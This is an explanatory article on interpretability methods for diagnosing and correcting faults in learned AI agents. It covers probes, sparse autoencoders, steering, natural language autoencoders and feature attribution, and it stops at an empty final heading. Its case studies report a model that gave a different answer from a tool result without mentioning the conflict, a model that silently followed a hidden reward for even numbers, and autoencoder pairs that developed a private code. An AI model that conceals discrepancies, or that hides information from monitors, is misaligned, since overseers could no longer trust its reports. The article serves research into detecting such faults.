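# Interpretability as a design goal for deployed AI agents: debugging, correction by engineers, and the safety case

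## What does it mean to inspect and correct a learned agent?

Interpretability is the study of how the numbers inside a trained neural network produce its outputs. A learned agent is a system that uses such a network to choose actions over many steps, such as software that books a flight by clicking through web pages, a program that plays a video game, or a controller that steers a car. Engineers who make interpretability a design goal for an agent want to trace a bad action to something inside the system, change that thing, and know what else the change affects, as they already do with ordinary software. Nobody can yet do all of this reliably for a large network, though parts of it work under particular conditions.

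### Faults in written code and faults in trained networks

In February 2014 Apple issued a security update for iPhones without saying what was wrong. The fault was in Apple's published source code, and the blog post *Apple's SSL/TLS bug* (ImperialViolet, 2014) explains it. When a device opens an encrypted connection, one function checks the server's signature to confirm which server the device has reached. In that function, an instruction to jump to the end appears twice in a row. The first copy runs only if an earlier step has failed, but the second always runs, so the function skips the signature check and reports success even when the signature is bad. Deleting the duplicate line fixes the fault.

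The bug was hard to find. Two common compilers gave no warning about it, and a test that caught it would have needed a specially written server that could send invalid messages. But once somebody looked at the right line, they could fully explain the behaviour and easily see what changing the line would do.

Faults in larger systems can be just as local. On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to one unprotected conversion of a number from one format to another, in the unit that measures the rocket's orientation. When the conversion failed, the unit's computer shut down, as its specification required, and the backup unit ran identical software. Investigators recovered both units from the debris and found that their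 memory contents, a simulation that reproduced the failure, and the source code were all consistent with one another.

With a trained network, engineers can still read the memory and rerun the failure, but they have no source code that describes the behaviour. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by 29 researchers, points out that developers design only the training process and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. The blog Astral Codex Ten repeats a common description of such models as "grown, not built". The mechanisms are in the weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts. An engineer can print every weight but will not find a rule such as "click only on buttons that exist" written among them.

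Engineers usually repair a neural network without examining its internals. In *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks*, Zohra and Johnson (2025) interviewed four researchers who maintain such systems. One had found that a model did badly on names that sounded as if they came from a particular ethnic group, and had then collected more data containing such names and retrained the model. This is a sensible repair, but the engineer still doesn't know what was wrong inside the model or what else the retraining changed. Zohra and Johnson conclude that existing tools often flag a problem without helping anyone understand its cause. Their complaint is plausible, but four interviews, all with academics, are weak evidence for a claim about the whole profession.

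### The parts of a learned agent

The policy is the learned rule by which an agent turns what it observes into an action. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) write it as a function π that takes the history up to step t and the observation at t, and returns the action at t. The history includes the agent's own earlier actions, so a mistake at step 3 becomes part of the input at step 4. In the web agents they study, a large language model (LLM) computes π, writing text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Ordinary code around the model turns each web page into text and carries out the model's commands.

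Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while processing one input. They change with each input, unlike the weights, which stay the same from one input to the next. At each layer of a language model, the activations form a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, which engineers treat as a point in a space with that many dimensions.

Researchers found early on that a single number in the list, or "neuron", responds to several unrelated things. Astral Codex Ten gives a toy example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". A hundred neurons make 4,950 such pairs, so a network could hold far more concepts than it has neurons, provided that only a few concepts are active at once. This idea, called superposition, is the main reason the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats individual neurons as poor units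 of interpretation.

The usual unit of analysis is the feature, a direction in activation space that corresponds to something a person can name. But Sharkey and colleagues concede that the field has no satisfying formal definition of a feature, and they cite evidence that some models represent some concepts in ways no single direction captures.

An engineer can find a feature for a known property by training a probe, a small classifier that reads that property from activations. The engineer collects activations from inputs with and without the property, then fits a direction that separates the two groups. A probe takes little compute, but it can only find properties that somebody thought to label.

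A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits activations into many features, few of them active at once, and needs no labels. It is a small network with two layers. The first expands the activation into a much longer list of numbers, which training pushes to be mostly zeros, and the second rebuilds the original activation from that list. Each entry in the list is a candidate feature, and a person or another model has to work out what it tracks. The rebuilding loses information. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which researchers put an SAE with 16 million features into GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, and ran the model on the rebuilt activations. It then predicted text only as well as a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power. A newer tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), turns an activation into text and the text back into an activation.

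### Reading, ablating and steering: an example with numbers

Suppose a layer's activation has only two numbers, and on some web page it is h = (2, 1). Suppose also that a probe has produced the direction d = (0.6, 0.8), which tracks "the agent is about to click on something that is not on the page". The direction has length 1, since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.

To read the feature, the engineer multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, which gives h·d = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. If labelled examples suggest that readings above 1.5 usually precede a bad click, this page's reading of 2.0 triggers an alarm.

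The alarm does not show that the direction causes anything, so the engineer can test this with ablation, which means removing a direction or component to see what depends on it. Here the engineer subtracts the part of h that lies along d: (2, 1) − 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). The new reading is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. The engineer then lets the network continue from the altered activation. If the agent now picks a real button, the bad click depended on this direction. If it makes the same bad click, the probe may have found something that only accompanies the fault.

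Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations while it runs. Adding 3d to h gives (2 + 1.8, 1 + 2.4) = (3.8, 3.4), and the reading rises to 5.0. If the diagnosis is right, this should make the bad click more likely, so steering is a useful check. To suppress the fault, the engineer would subtract a multiple of d instead.

The same two numbers could also encode a second feature, e = (1, 0), which tracks "this page has a menu". The agent needs this information.

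| | Activation | Reading along d | Reading along e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 1) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| After ablating d | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 0.8 |
| After steering by 3d | (3.8, 3.4) | 5.0 | 3.8 |

The engineer changed only d, but the reading along e also moved because the two directions are not perpendicular. A plane can have at most two mutually perpendicular directions, and a thousand-dimensional space can have at most a thousand. If superposition is right, and a network represents more features than it has dimensions, some features must overlap, and editing one will disturb others. Engineers have to measure how much this matters in a real model.

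### The trace, the model's own account, and the internals

Most investigations of a misbehaving agent begin with the trace, the record of its observations, written reasoning, messages and tool calls. *Transparency in Agentic AI*, by Raza, Radwan and colleagues, lists plans, memory, and tool inputs and outputs among the things people may want to examine in an agent, and a good trace captures the written form of all of these. It shows what happened and at which step. Reading it requires no access to the network's internals, so tools that work on traces are black-box tools. But a trace cannot settle why the agent acted as it did. For example, a trace might show an agent trying to type into a search box that the page does not have. The model may have misread the page, or it may have been set on searching whatever the page contained, and the trace could look the same in both cases. Collecting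 more traces helps with other questions. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026), a paper on evaluating agents, notes that watching an agent over weeks of real use reveals slow drift and rare failures but leaves causation unresolved.

An engineer can also ask the model why it acted, or read the reasoning it wrote before acting, but either account is more output from the same network. Sharkey and colleagues note that reading a model's written reasoning makes no direct use of its internals, and that several experiments have found such reasoning not entirely faithful to the process behind the answer. Barez, in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, describes the typical failure, in which a model asked why it gave an answer makes up a justification after the fact. Self-explanation still has some value. *Conversable Complexity* (2026), which discusses groups of interacting LLM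 agents, cites recent work that finds models have a limited but real capacity to report on their own internal states. An engineer can treat the model's explanation as an easily obtained hypothesis and test it some other way.

Activations and weights are the only ones of these objects that let an engineer run the kind of experiment in the table above, changing one internal quantity while holding the input fixed and watching the action. Tools that do this are called white-box tools. They require access to the network itself, which a company that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have. They can also reveal when a model gets the right answer for a bad reason. Sharkey and colleagues mention image classifiers that recognised fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them, which would improve their scores on a test set full of anglers' photographs.

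Engineers can also misread a model's internals. A probe can succeed on activations that don't affect the output, and a feature's name is a human guess that may fit every available example and still be wrong. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a translation model in whose training data every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that is active whenever the model chooses a masculine word might track "doctor" or "male", and an engineer can't tell which from that data. If it tracks "doctor", the model assigns gender by profession, which is a bias, whereas if it tracks "male", the model may simply be recording the gender stated in the sentence. To find out, the engineer needs inputs with female doctors or men who aren't doctors. This work is slow, and *Agentic Cognitive Depth* ranks interpretability as the most precise way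 to study an agent but the hardest to scale.

### Who needs the explanation, and when engineers build for it

People use the word "explanation" for two different things. Barez describes a family doctor who doubts a diagnosis suggested by an AI system and asks for the reason. He says a good answer uses medical terms and makes a mistake easy for the doctor to spot, and he doesn't judge it by whether it persuades the doctor. An auditor or regulator needs something else, perhaps a record showing that a decision complied with a rule. None of these people needs to be able to change the network.

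An engineer debugging a model needs to know what to change in it. A statement like "the model gave too much weight to fatigue" may be true and useful to a doctor without identifying that change. A direction of several thousand numbers can be enough for a repair, but it would mean nothing to the doctor. Barez wants to connect the two. In his proposal, the doctor objects that a standard assumption about iron deficiency does not hold for a particular patient, software finds and edits the responsible part of the model, and further checks confirm that the model can still suggest iron deficiency for other patients. He presents this as a research agenda, and nobody has yet built the whole system. The final checks matter because a repair that stopped the model from ever considering iron deficiency would be worse than the original fault.

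Engineers also differ over when to address interpretability. Most of the tools above apply after training, to a network optimised for performance alone. This approach is practical because the network already exists and stays as capable as it was, but its internals may be very hard to analyse. The alternative is to design a model for inspection from the start. Early interpretability research often did this with small models such as decision trees, which a person can read directly. More recent work uses concept bottlenecks, layers that force every decision to pass through named concepts.

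### What debuggability would require

For a learned agent to be debuggable in the way Apple's function was, engineers would have to find the mechanism responsible for a fault, change it with a predictable effect and no damage elsewhere, and state the range of inputs over which the diagnosis and the fix hold. Lee and colleagues similarly ask for a stable causal unit, predictable effects from intervening on it, and clear criteria for success or failure. They judge that many current interpretations fall short. Changing a feature often alters several behaviours at once, or works on one input and fails on a similar one, and several features may appear to control the same behaviour.

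The experiment by Aghzal and colleagues shows how much these requirements can differ. They ran a web agent on live websites, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model. At each step the agent had to choose from a list of the actions available on the page. Over 300 episodes it took 2,071 actions, and 32.6% of them were not on the list, typically attempts to use a search box that did not exist.

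The researchers could not determine which parts of the network produced the error, or what on the page triggered it. They strengthened and weakened different parts, alone and in combination, and the best combination corrected 8.9% of the invented actions while spoiling 2.4% of the valid ones. Yet a probe of the model's activations could detect the fault before the model wrote any tokens, with an AUC of 0.80. (AUC is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen bad case than to a randomly chosen good one; guessing gives 0.5.)

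Steering worked much better than editing components. Pushing the activations along a probe's direction corrected up to 85% of the invented actions but turned 7% of valid actions into invented ones. In 1,000 actions with the same mix, 326 would be invented and 674 valid. Steering all of them at those rates would correct about 277 invented actions and spoil about 47 valid ones. That would leave about 96 invented actions, roughly half of them caused by the steering. An action counted as corrected if it appeared on the list, even if it was the wrong thing to click.

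The repair looked weakest in the range of inputs it could handle. When the researchers presented the list of actions as numbered lines instead of JSON, a common data format, the probe became much less accurate and steering lost much of its effect. A developer might make that change without thinking of it as a change to the agent. This is one fault in one small model, and a larger model might behave differently. But the result shows that a repair can work well in the setting where engineers developed it and still depend on a detail that nobody meant to rely on.

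Ariane 5 failed in a similar way. Its designers had identified seven variables whose conversion might fail but protected only four. They left the other three unprotected because they believed physical limits or a wide safety margin would keep the values small. The software had worked well on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 flew a different trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the inertial reference unit's requirements. The Inquiry Board concluded that every mission-critical device should carry a "declaration of limitation", a statement of the conditions under which it works.

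An edit to a learned agent needs a similar declaration, such as "this correction holds for pages presented in this format". The declared range has to be narrow enough to test thoroughly or prove something about, since nobody can check every text a language model might receive. It also has to match the conditions in which the agent will work if the edit is to count as evidence in a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

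## How do engineers trace a fault to a cause inside the model?

Debugging a learned agent is like debugging ordinary software, but it takes extra steps because nobody wrote down how the agent works. For example, Aghzal and colleagues studied a web agent that kept trying to use search boxes that did not exist. An engineer looking for the cause would work roughly as follows.

1. Reproduce the fault. A language model usually draws each token at random from a set of likely ones, so the same page can lead to a bad click on one run and a good one on the next. The engineer runs the page many times and records how often the fault appears.
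2. Collect matched good and bad runs, which should differ in little besides the fault. If the bad runs all come from shopping sites and the good ones from news sites, a comparison of their activations will mostly find shopping.
3. Form a hypothesis from the internals with a probe, an SAE or an NLA. Perhaps the model represents a search box on every page that lists products.
4. Test the hypothesis by intervention. The engineer ablates or steers the suspected feature and checks whether the bad clicks change as the hypothesis predicts.
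5. Trace the feature to its origin in training. It may come from faulty examples, or from an objective that rewarded the wrong thing.
6. Confirm the diagnosis by a method that doesn't share the weaknesses of the first.

Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, have traced one fault back to training data. OpenAI researchers have developed a method based on matched runs and intervention.

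### Turning activations into text

A probe finds only properties that somebody thought to label, and an SAE produces features that somebody still has to interpret. These limits are awkward at the start of an investigation, when the engineer may not know why the model misbehaved. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) instead describe the model's activations in sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how researchers at Anthropic built NLAs and used them to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release.

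An NLA has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer describes an activation in a few short paragraphs. Its prompt asks for the description, and engineers insert the activation into that prompt in place of one token's embedding. The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and estimates the original activation.

If h is the original activation and ĥ is the estimate, the reconstruction loss is the average squared distance between them:

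L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The researchers report a more readable figure, the fraction of variance explained (FVE). It compares the loss with the error that would result from always guessing the average activation, h̄:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Suppose guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA gives an error of 0.15. Then the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. A score of 0 means the text was no more useful than guessing the average, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. Anthropic's NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

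The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, which adjusts its weights to bring ĥ closer to h. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes those that led to better reconstructions more likely.

This reward doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. The researchers kept it readable by first training both parts on summaries that another Claude model wrote, and by penalising the verbalizer for drifting too far. In early experiments without the summaries, some verbalizers began producing garbled text while their FVE rose. A high FVE therefore doesn't by itself mean that an explanation is good.

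### Why Claude answered English prompts in Russian

Early training versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian, Spanish or Arabic. In one case, the prompt mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. Someone reading only the trace might have concluded that the mention of vodka caused the switch.

The NLA explanations suggested a different cause. At tokens before the word "vodka", they already described the user as a non-native English speaker whose first language was Russian. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

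They then counted mentions of each language in the explanations for five transcripts, in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. The language of the eventual answer appeared in the explanations well before the model began to answer. Mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the NLA wasn't just naming languages at random.

The model seemed to settle on a language before the prompt gave any plausible reason to, so the researchers suspected that some training prompts had been mistakenly translated into English while their answers stayed in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would do better by guessing the original language from faint traces in the English, and it could then do the same in ordinary conversations. The researchers later found training data that matched this description.

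This is the most convincing of the NLA cases because the hypothesis predicted an odd kind of data that could easily not have existed. Finding the data doesn't establish how much of the switching it caused, but retraining without those pairs and counting the switches would. The NLA's contribution is also hard to judge, since an experienced engineer might have suspected mismatched languages from the transcripts alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reply that they can hardly imagine what question they could have asked with a more targeted tool to reach the same observation.

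### The tool result that Claude ignored

In another test of Opus 4.6, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned a different answer.

The trace is consistent with at least two explanations. The model might have detected the conflict and hidden it, or it might have worked out the answer in advance and made little use of the tool's result. An engineer would probably respond to the first with training on honesty and to the second with training on the use of tool results.

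The NLA explanations supported the second account. They described the model as having the answer 491 before the tool returned anything. They mentioned deception and an incorrect result only at the token where the model wrote its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model registered the mismatch as it answered and hadn't planned to deceive anyone.

They checked this with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each SAE feature contributed to an output. A gradient measures how much the output would change if an internal number changed slightly. In the graph, a feature for "ends in 91" was active while the model read the original question, and a feature for "ends in 92" was active on the tool's output. Both affected the final answer, but the first had a stronger effect. The graph doesn't depend on the verbalizer, so errors in the NLA's text would not have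 affected it. The graph supports the claim about the early calculation much better than the claim about intent, which rests on where the word "deception" appeared.

### How far engineers can trust the explanations

NLAs make things up, which researchers call confabulation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, describes an explanation that quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket" from a text that didn't contain them. An engineer can catch an invented quotation by checking the text, but can't check an explanation of the model's internal reasoning this way.

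Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that distinguish true claims in an explanation from false ones. Claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about details. For a passage on Korean historical records, an explanation might identify the subject correctly but name a source that the passage never mentions. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. Removing a true claim from an explanation worsened the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. All these results concern claims about the input text. The researchers assume that the same signs help in judging claims about the model's reasoning, which is reasonable but unproven.

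#### Editing an explanation to change the model's behaviour

NLAs also allow a causal test. An engineer can edit an explanation, run the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, and use the difference between the results as a steering direction. If the explanation described something the model was using, steering along that direction should change the output in the way the edit implies.

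The researchers tried this on a rhyme. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Opus 4.6 tends to end the next line with "rabbit". The NLA explanations mentioned rabbits at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers changed the rabbit and related words in the explanations to fit a mouse, then steered the model at the line break only. This worked roughly 50% of the time. With strong enough steering, the model stopped writing "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house", but some of the lines were strange. Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction didn't change the rhyme in Opus 4.6. It worked in an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

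A direction made from text full of the word "mouse" may push the model towards "mouse" whether or not it had planned a rhyme. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for a random odd number, while the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and steered at a single token of the prompt. Odd answers increased more than they did under a random direction. The edit didn't specify which kind of number to write, so the result is better evidence that the explanation had captured something the model used. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

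#### The problem with scoring by reconstruction

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to the scoring itself. A sentence can identify an activation yet misdescribe what it does, just as a nickname can identify a person without describing them accurately. For example, *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that explanations from a related method by Chalnev picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet simple linear probes classified the same activations better.

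*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested individual claims from a publicly released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Dingeto changed one specific claim at a time to a false alternative, and the reconstruction got worse for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. The true figure is probably higher, because the test also missed most cases of a topic that he knew the activation contained. Still, the reconstruction seems to have depended mainly on the gist, which would explain why false details survive training.

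Dingeto studied small artificial models for which he knew the correct description of every activation. In all five standard training runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed a private code, in which false wording carried information that only that pair used. Swapping in a separately trained reconstructor exposed the code, because it removed most of the effect of the false wording but left the effect of true claims intact. Anthropic's NLAs show little sign of such codes, since paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French barely lowered the FVE. The swap would still be a sensible check on any NLA that engineers rely on.

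The verbalizer might also ignore what the model is doing and just reword the nearby text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests NLAs on models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The explanations contained the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. Rewording can't easily account for this, although the hints may have helped the verbalizer guess the word. The verbalizers were trained only on the original models, so engineers may not need a new NLA for every fine-tuned copy.

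#### Whether an NLA can tell what caused an error

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, come closest to testing what a debugger needs. They gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct answer marked by a black square, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. When the model got the last question wrong, they could remove the square and ask again to find out whether the square had misled it. The natural language autoencoder had to produce text, from an activation alone, that would let a judge separate 438 errors caused by the square from 438 that would have happened anyway.

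Performance on this task improved early in NLA training, then levelled off. Bazzani and Mossing's changes to the method helped with most other tasks, but none helped much with this one. They suggest that the information may not be in the activations, because a model has no obvious need to represent what it would have answered to a different prompt. They also cite an experiment by Karvonen and colleagues, in which NLAs were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour.

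This matters because asking what caused an error means asking what would have happened if something had been different. An engineer can get hypotheses from an NLA, but has to test them by changing something and running the model again, as the researchers did with the vodka.

Longer training may not fix the problem, because on two of Bazzani and Mossing's other tests, explanations became less useful as reconstruction kept improving. Rewarding true claims briefly at the end of training made the checkable claims more accurate, but rewarding them throughout training made the explanations vague.

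NLAs also use a lot of computing power. Explaining a single activation takes about 500 tokens of output, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to explain every token in a transcript of more than about 10,000 tokens. An agent can easily produce a longer trace, so the engineer needs some idea of where to look. Even with these limits, NLAs helped automated auditors find a planted fault in a contest that Anthropic ran.

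### Ranking features by their effect on a bad answer

An SAE may have two million features, and steering with each of them in turn would take far too much computing power. OpenAI's researchers had previously narrowed the search by comparing a model before and after a harmful round of training and testing only the features whose activity had changed most. But the feature that changes most may have nothing to do with the fault, and engineers often don't have a copy of the model without the fault to compare against.

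Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, instead rank SAE features, also called latents, by an estimate of how much each contributed to a bad answer. Their method needs only one model, provided it sometimes answers the same prompt well and sometimes badly.

#### Deriving the score

Let a be the activation at one token of the prompt, and d the direction of a feature. The feature's strength is a·d, as in the earlier two-number example. Let ā be the average activation over many ordinary prompts, so ā·d is the feature's usual strength.

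Let L now be the log-loss of the bad answer, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives it. A higher L means a less likely answer. If the feature helped cause the bad answer, resetting the feature to its usual strength should raise L.

Measuring this directly would take a separate run of the model for every feature. The researchers estimate it from a gradient, which they can compute for all features at once. Let g be the gradient of L with respect to a. Then g·d is the slope of L along the feature, or how fast the loss changes as the feature gets stronger. Resetting the feature changes its strength by (ā − a)·d. For a small change, the effect on L is approximately the slope multiplied by the distance:

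change in L ≈ (g·d)((ā − a)·d)

Reversing the order of the subtraction gives the attribution score:

δ = −(g·d)((a − ā)·d)

Suppose that g·d = −0.4, so strengthening the feature makes the bad answer more likely, and that (a − ā)·d = 2, so the feature is well above its usual strength. Then δ = −(−0.4)(2) = 0.8. Resetting the feature would raise the loss by about 0.8 and cut the probability of the bad answer to about 45% of its former value, since e^(−0.8) ≈ 0.45.

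A feature might score high just because it helps the model write any answer, so the researchers compute the same score for a good answer to the same prompt and subtract it. If the feature scores 0.1 for the good answer, the difference is 0.7. The feature's strength is the same in both calculations because the prompt is the same, so the whole difference comes from the slope, which must be −0.05 for the good answer in this example. The researchers then average the differences over the tokens of the prompt and over many pairs of answers.

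A feature scores high only if it is active in the case at hand and can produce the bad answer. A feature at its usual strength scores zero, even if a small change in it would strongly affect the answer. Such a feature might be useful for steering the model, but it didn't cause this answer.

The approximation works only if the slope stays about the same all the way from a·d to ā·d. Some functions inside a network level off, and a strongly active feature can be on the flat part. Its slope might then be −0.01, which gives a score of 0.02, even if resetting the feature would remove the fault entirely. Engineers can reduce this error by measuring the slope at several points between a·d and ā·d, though this takes more computation.

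#### What the method found

The first model had learned to give inaccurate health information and then become harmful in other ways nobody had trained it for. Dupre la Tour and Mossing collected 35 pairs of harmful and acceptable answers and took the 100 features whose attribution differed most between the two. The words most closely associated with these features included "outrage", "fraudulent" and "immoral".

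A feature with a suggestive name may not cause the fault, so the researchers tested each feature by steering with it. They suppressed it in the faulty model to see whether harmful answers became rarer, and strengthened it in a model without the fault to see whether harmful answers appeared. A separate language model graded the results. Many of the 100 features changed behaviour in the expected direction by more than random features typically did.

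The second model sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. This time the researchers used 148 pairs, and again many of the top features could strengthen or weaken the fault.

In both cases, Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared attribution with their older method, which picks the 100 features whose activity differs most between the faulty and the healthy model. The attribution list contained more features that could change the behaviour, and their average effect was larger. They expect the older method to do even worse when training has changed many things at once. Comparing two models can still work well after narrow training. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave a natural language autoencoder the difference in activations between a model trained with a secret word and the original model,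 and recovered the word for most of the models they tried.

The same feature ranked first in the attribution list for both faults. The researchers call it the "provocative" feature because it responds to heated political argument and makes the model's text aggressive and extreme. Strengthening it in a healthy model caused a 53% increase in harmful answers and a 40% increase in undesirable validation. Both were the largest effects of any feature they tested.

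An engineer who treated the two faults separately would probably have missed this connection. But a feature that makes a model extreme in general could produce many kinds of bad behaviour when strengthened, without being the usual cause of any of them. The attribution scores count against this explanation because they depend on the feature being active in the actual bad cases, whereas the 53% and 40% figures don't, because they come from artificially strengthening the feature in a model that had been behaving well.

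In the first case, the researchers also knew from the start what had gone wrong in training. Their method located features involved in the fault. Tracing such a feature to an unknown training error would take a further search, like Anthropic's search for the mistranslated pairs.

### Reading a tool call before the agent makes it

Both methods examine a fault after it has happened. An agent that sends money or deletes files may not be able to undo the action, so several groups have tried to read its decision from the activations before it acts.

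In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) trained probes to predict whether an agent's next step required a tool. Probes on SAE features were right on 75.3% of steps for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B and 71.4% for Google's Gemma 3 27B. About half of the steps needed a tool, so guessing would score about 50%. Probes on the raw activations did better, at 81.8% and 81.0%. Tatsat and Shater keep the SAE version because an engineer can see which features triggered a warning.

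GPT-OSS failed to call a tool on 34.2% of the steps that needed one, and the probe flagged about 75.5% of these misses. It flagged about 74% of all steps that needed a tool, so it did no better on the steps where the agent went wrong. It also wrongly flagged about 23% of the steps that needed no tool. The probe detects that the task calls for a tool, so someone has to compare its output with what the agent then does to find a missed call.

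The probe may be detecting topics rather than a decision, since its most important features have labels such as "numbers and numerical data" and "legal and formal language". Tatsat and Shater removed the top features and found that the probe's output changed, at least for GPT-OSS. As they acknowledge, this tests whether the probe depends on those features, not whether the agent does.

In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) averaged the activations from two or three requests for each tool, then predicted the tool for a new request by finding the average closest to its activations. The predictions were good, but a program that used only the text of the request predicted about as well. So reading the tool from the activations doesn't establish that the model has chosen it.

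Wu and colleagues got better evidence by steering the model. They subtracted one tool's average activation from another's and added the difference to the model's activations before it wrote anything. Across eight models, this switched the call to the intended tool in 56% to 78% of cases. Without steering, the model named that tool at most 1% of the time, and random directions of the same length switched no more than 3 of 210 pairs. Steering also worked about half the time among airline tools that all shared one topic, so topic can't be the whole explanation. It failed completely for near-synonyms such as "send email" and "send message", which are the tools an agent seems most likely to confuse.

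Engineers can also use these averages to help predict wrong calls. A request that is about equally close to two tools is more likely to go wrong. This signal reached an AUC of 0.61 to 0.78 on four models, though the lower end is not much better than guessing.

Some of these decisions seem to form very early. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) reports that, before a reasoning model had written any of its reasoning, probes could predict whether it would call a tool, and that steering could reverse the decision. Steering with a direction of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed no decisions. If an agent has largely settled on an action before it writes any reasoning, an engineer who looks for the cause in that reasoning may miss it.

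*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) traces the decision to the instructions and tool descriptions that surround a user's request, which make calling a tool the model's default. The content of the request then suppresses this default when no tool is needed. On this account, an engineer who finds an agent making unnecessary calls should examine the surrounding instructions as well as the model.

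### Cause or correlate?

Lee and colleagues raise the most general objection to this work. They argue that a feature with unpredictable effects is just a direction that happens to correlate with the fault, and no longer resembles a component that an engineer could repair. They cite a feature that governed whether a model refused a request. Researchers had found it with an SAE trained on chat-formatted text, and it failed to carry over to ordinary web text.

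It is easy to mistake what a tool-call probe detects. A probe labelled "this step needs a tool" can be accurate because the model is about to call one, because the model represents the need but won't act on it, or because the request contains many numbers. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) separates the first two by training one probe on what the model did and another on whether it needed a tool. Steering along the first probe's direction changed the model's actions. The researchers didn't try to validate the second probe this way, because no output reveals what a model "knows", and they describe that result as correlational.

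Several tests can separate a cause from something that merely accompanies the fault.

| Test | If the feature causes the fault | If it only accompanies the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate the feature in bad runs | The fault becomes rarer | The fault continues |
| Strengthen it in good runs | The fault appears | Little changes |
| Steer with a random direction of the same size | The random direction has much less effect | Both directions have similar effects |
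| Try inputs that separate the fault from its usual topic or format | The feature still follows the fault | The feature follows the topic or format |

No single test is decisive. Ablating a feature that caused the fault may not stop it, because the network can have a second route to the same bad action. Strengthening a feature can also produce the fault even if that feature played no part in the original one. A random direction is a weak control if changing the suspected feature damages the model generally, so Wu and colleagues also compared their direction with one that only made the tool's name more likely. Their direction switched more tool calls in the middle layers of the three models they checked.

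The last row of the table is probably the easiest for engineers to skip, because it requires inventing inputs that the original data lacked. The web agent's diagnosis also ran into trouble there, when Aghzal and colleagues changed the format of the action list and the probe lost much of its accuracy.

Lee and colleagues want diagnoses to be falsifiable, so the engineer has to commit to a prediction that a test could prove wrong before running it. "This feature is involved in invented clicks" is too vague, since almost any result would fit it. A better diagnosis for the web agent would be "on product pages without a search box, in either list format, ablating this direction will cut invented clicks from a third of actions to under a tenth, and will spoil fewer than 2% of valid clicks". If invented clicks fall only to a quarter of actions, or fall in only one format, the diagnosis is wrong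 or too broad, and the engineer has to go back to the matched runs.

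## How is a located fault corrected, and does the correction last?

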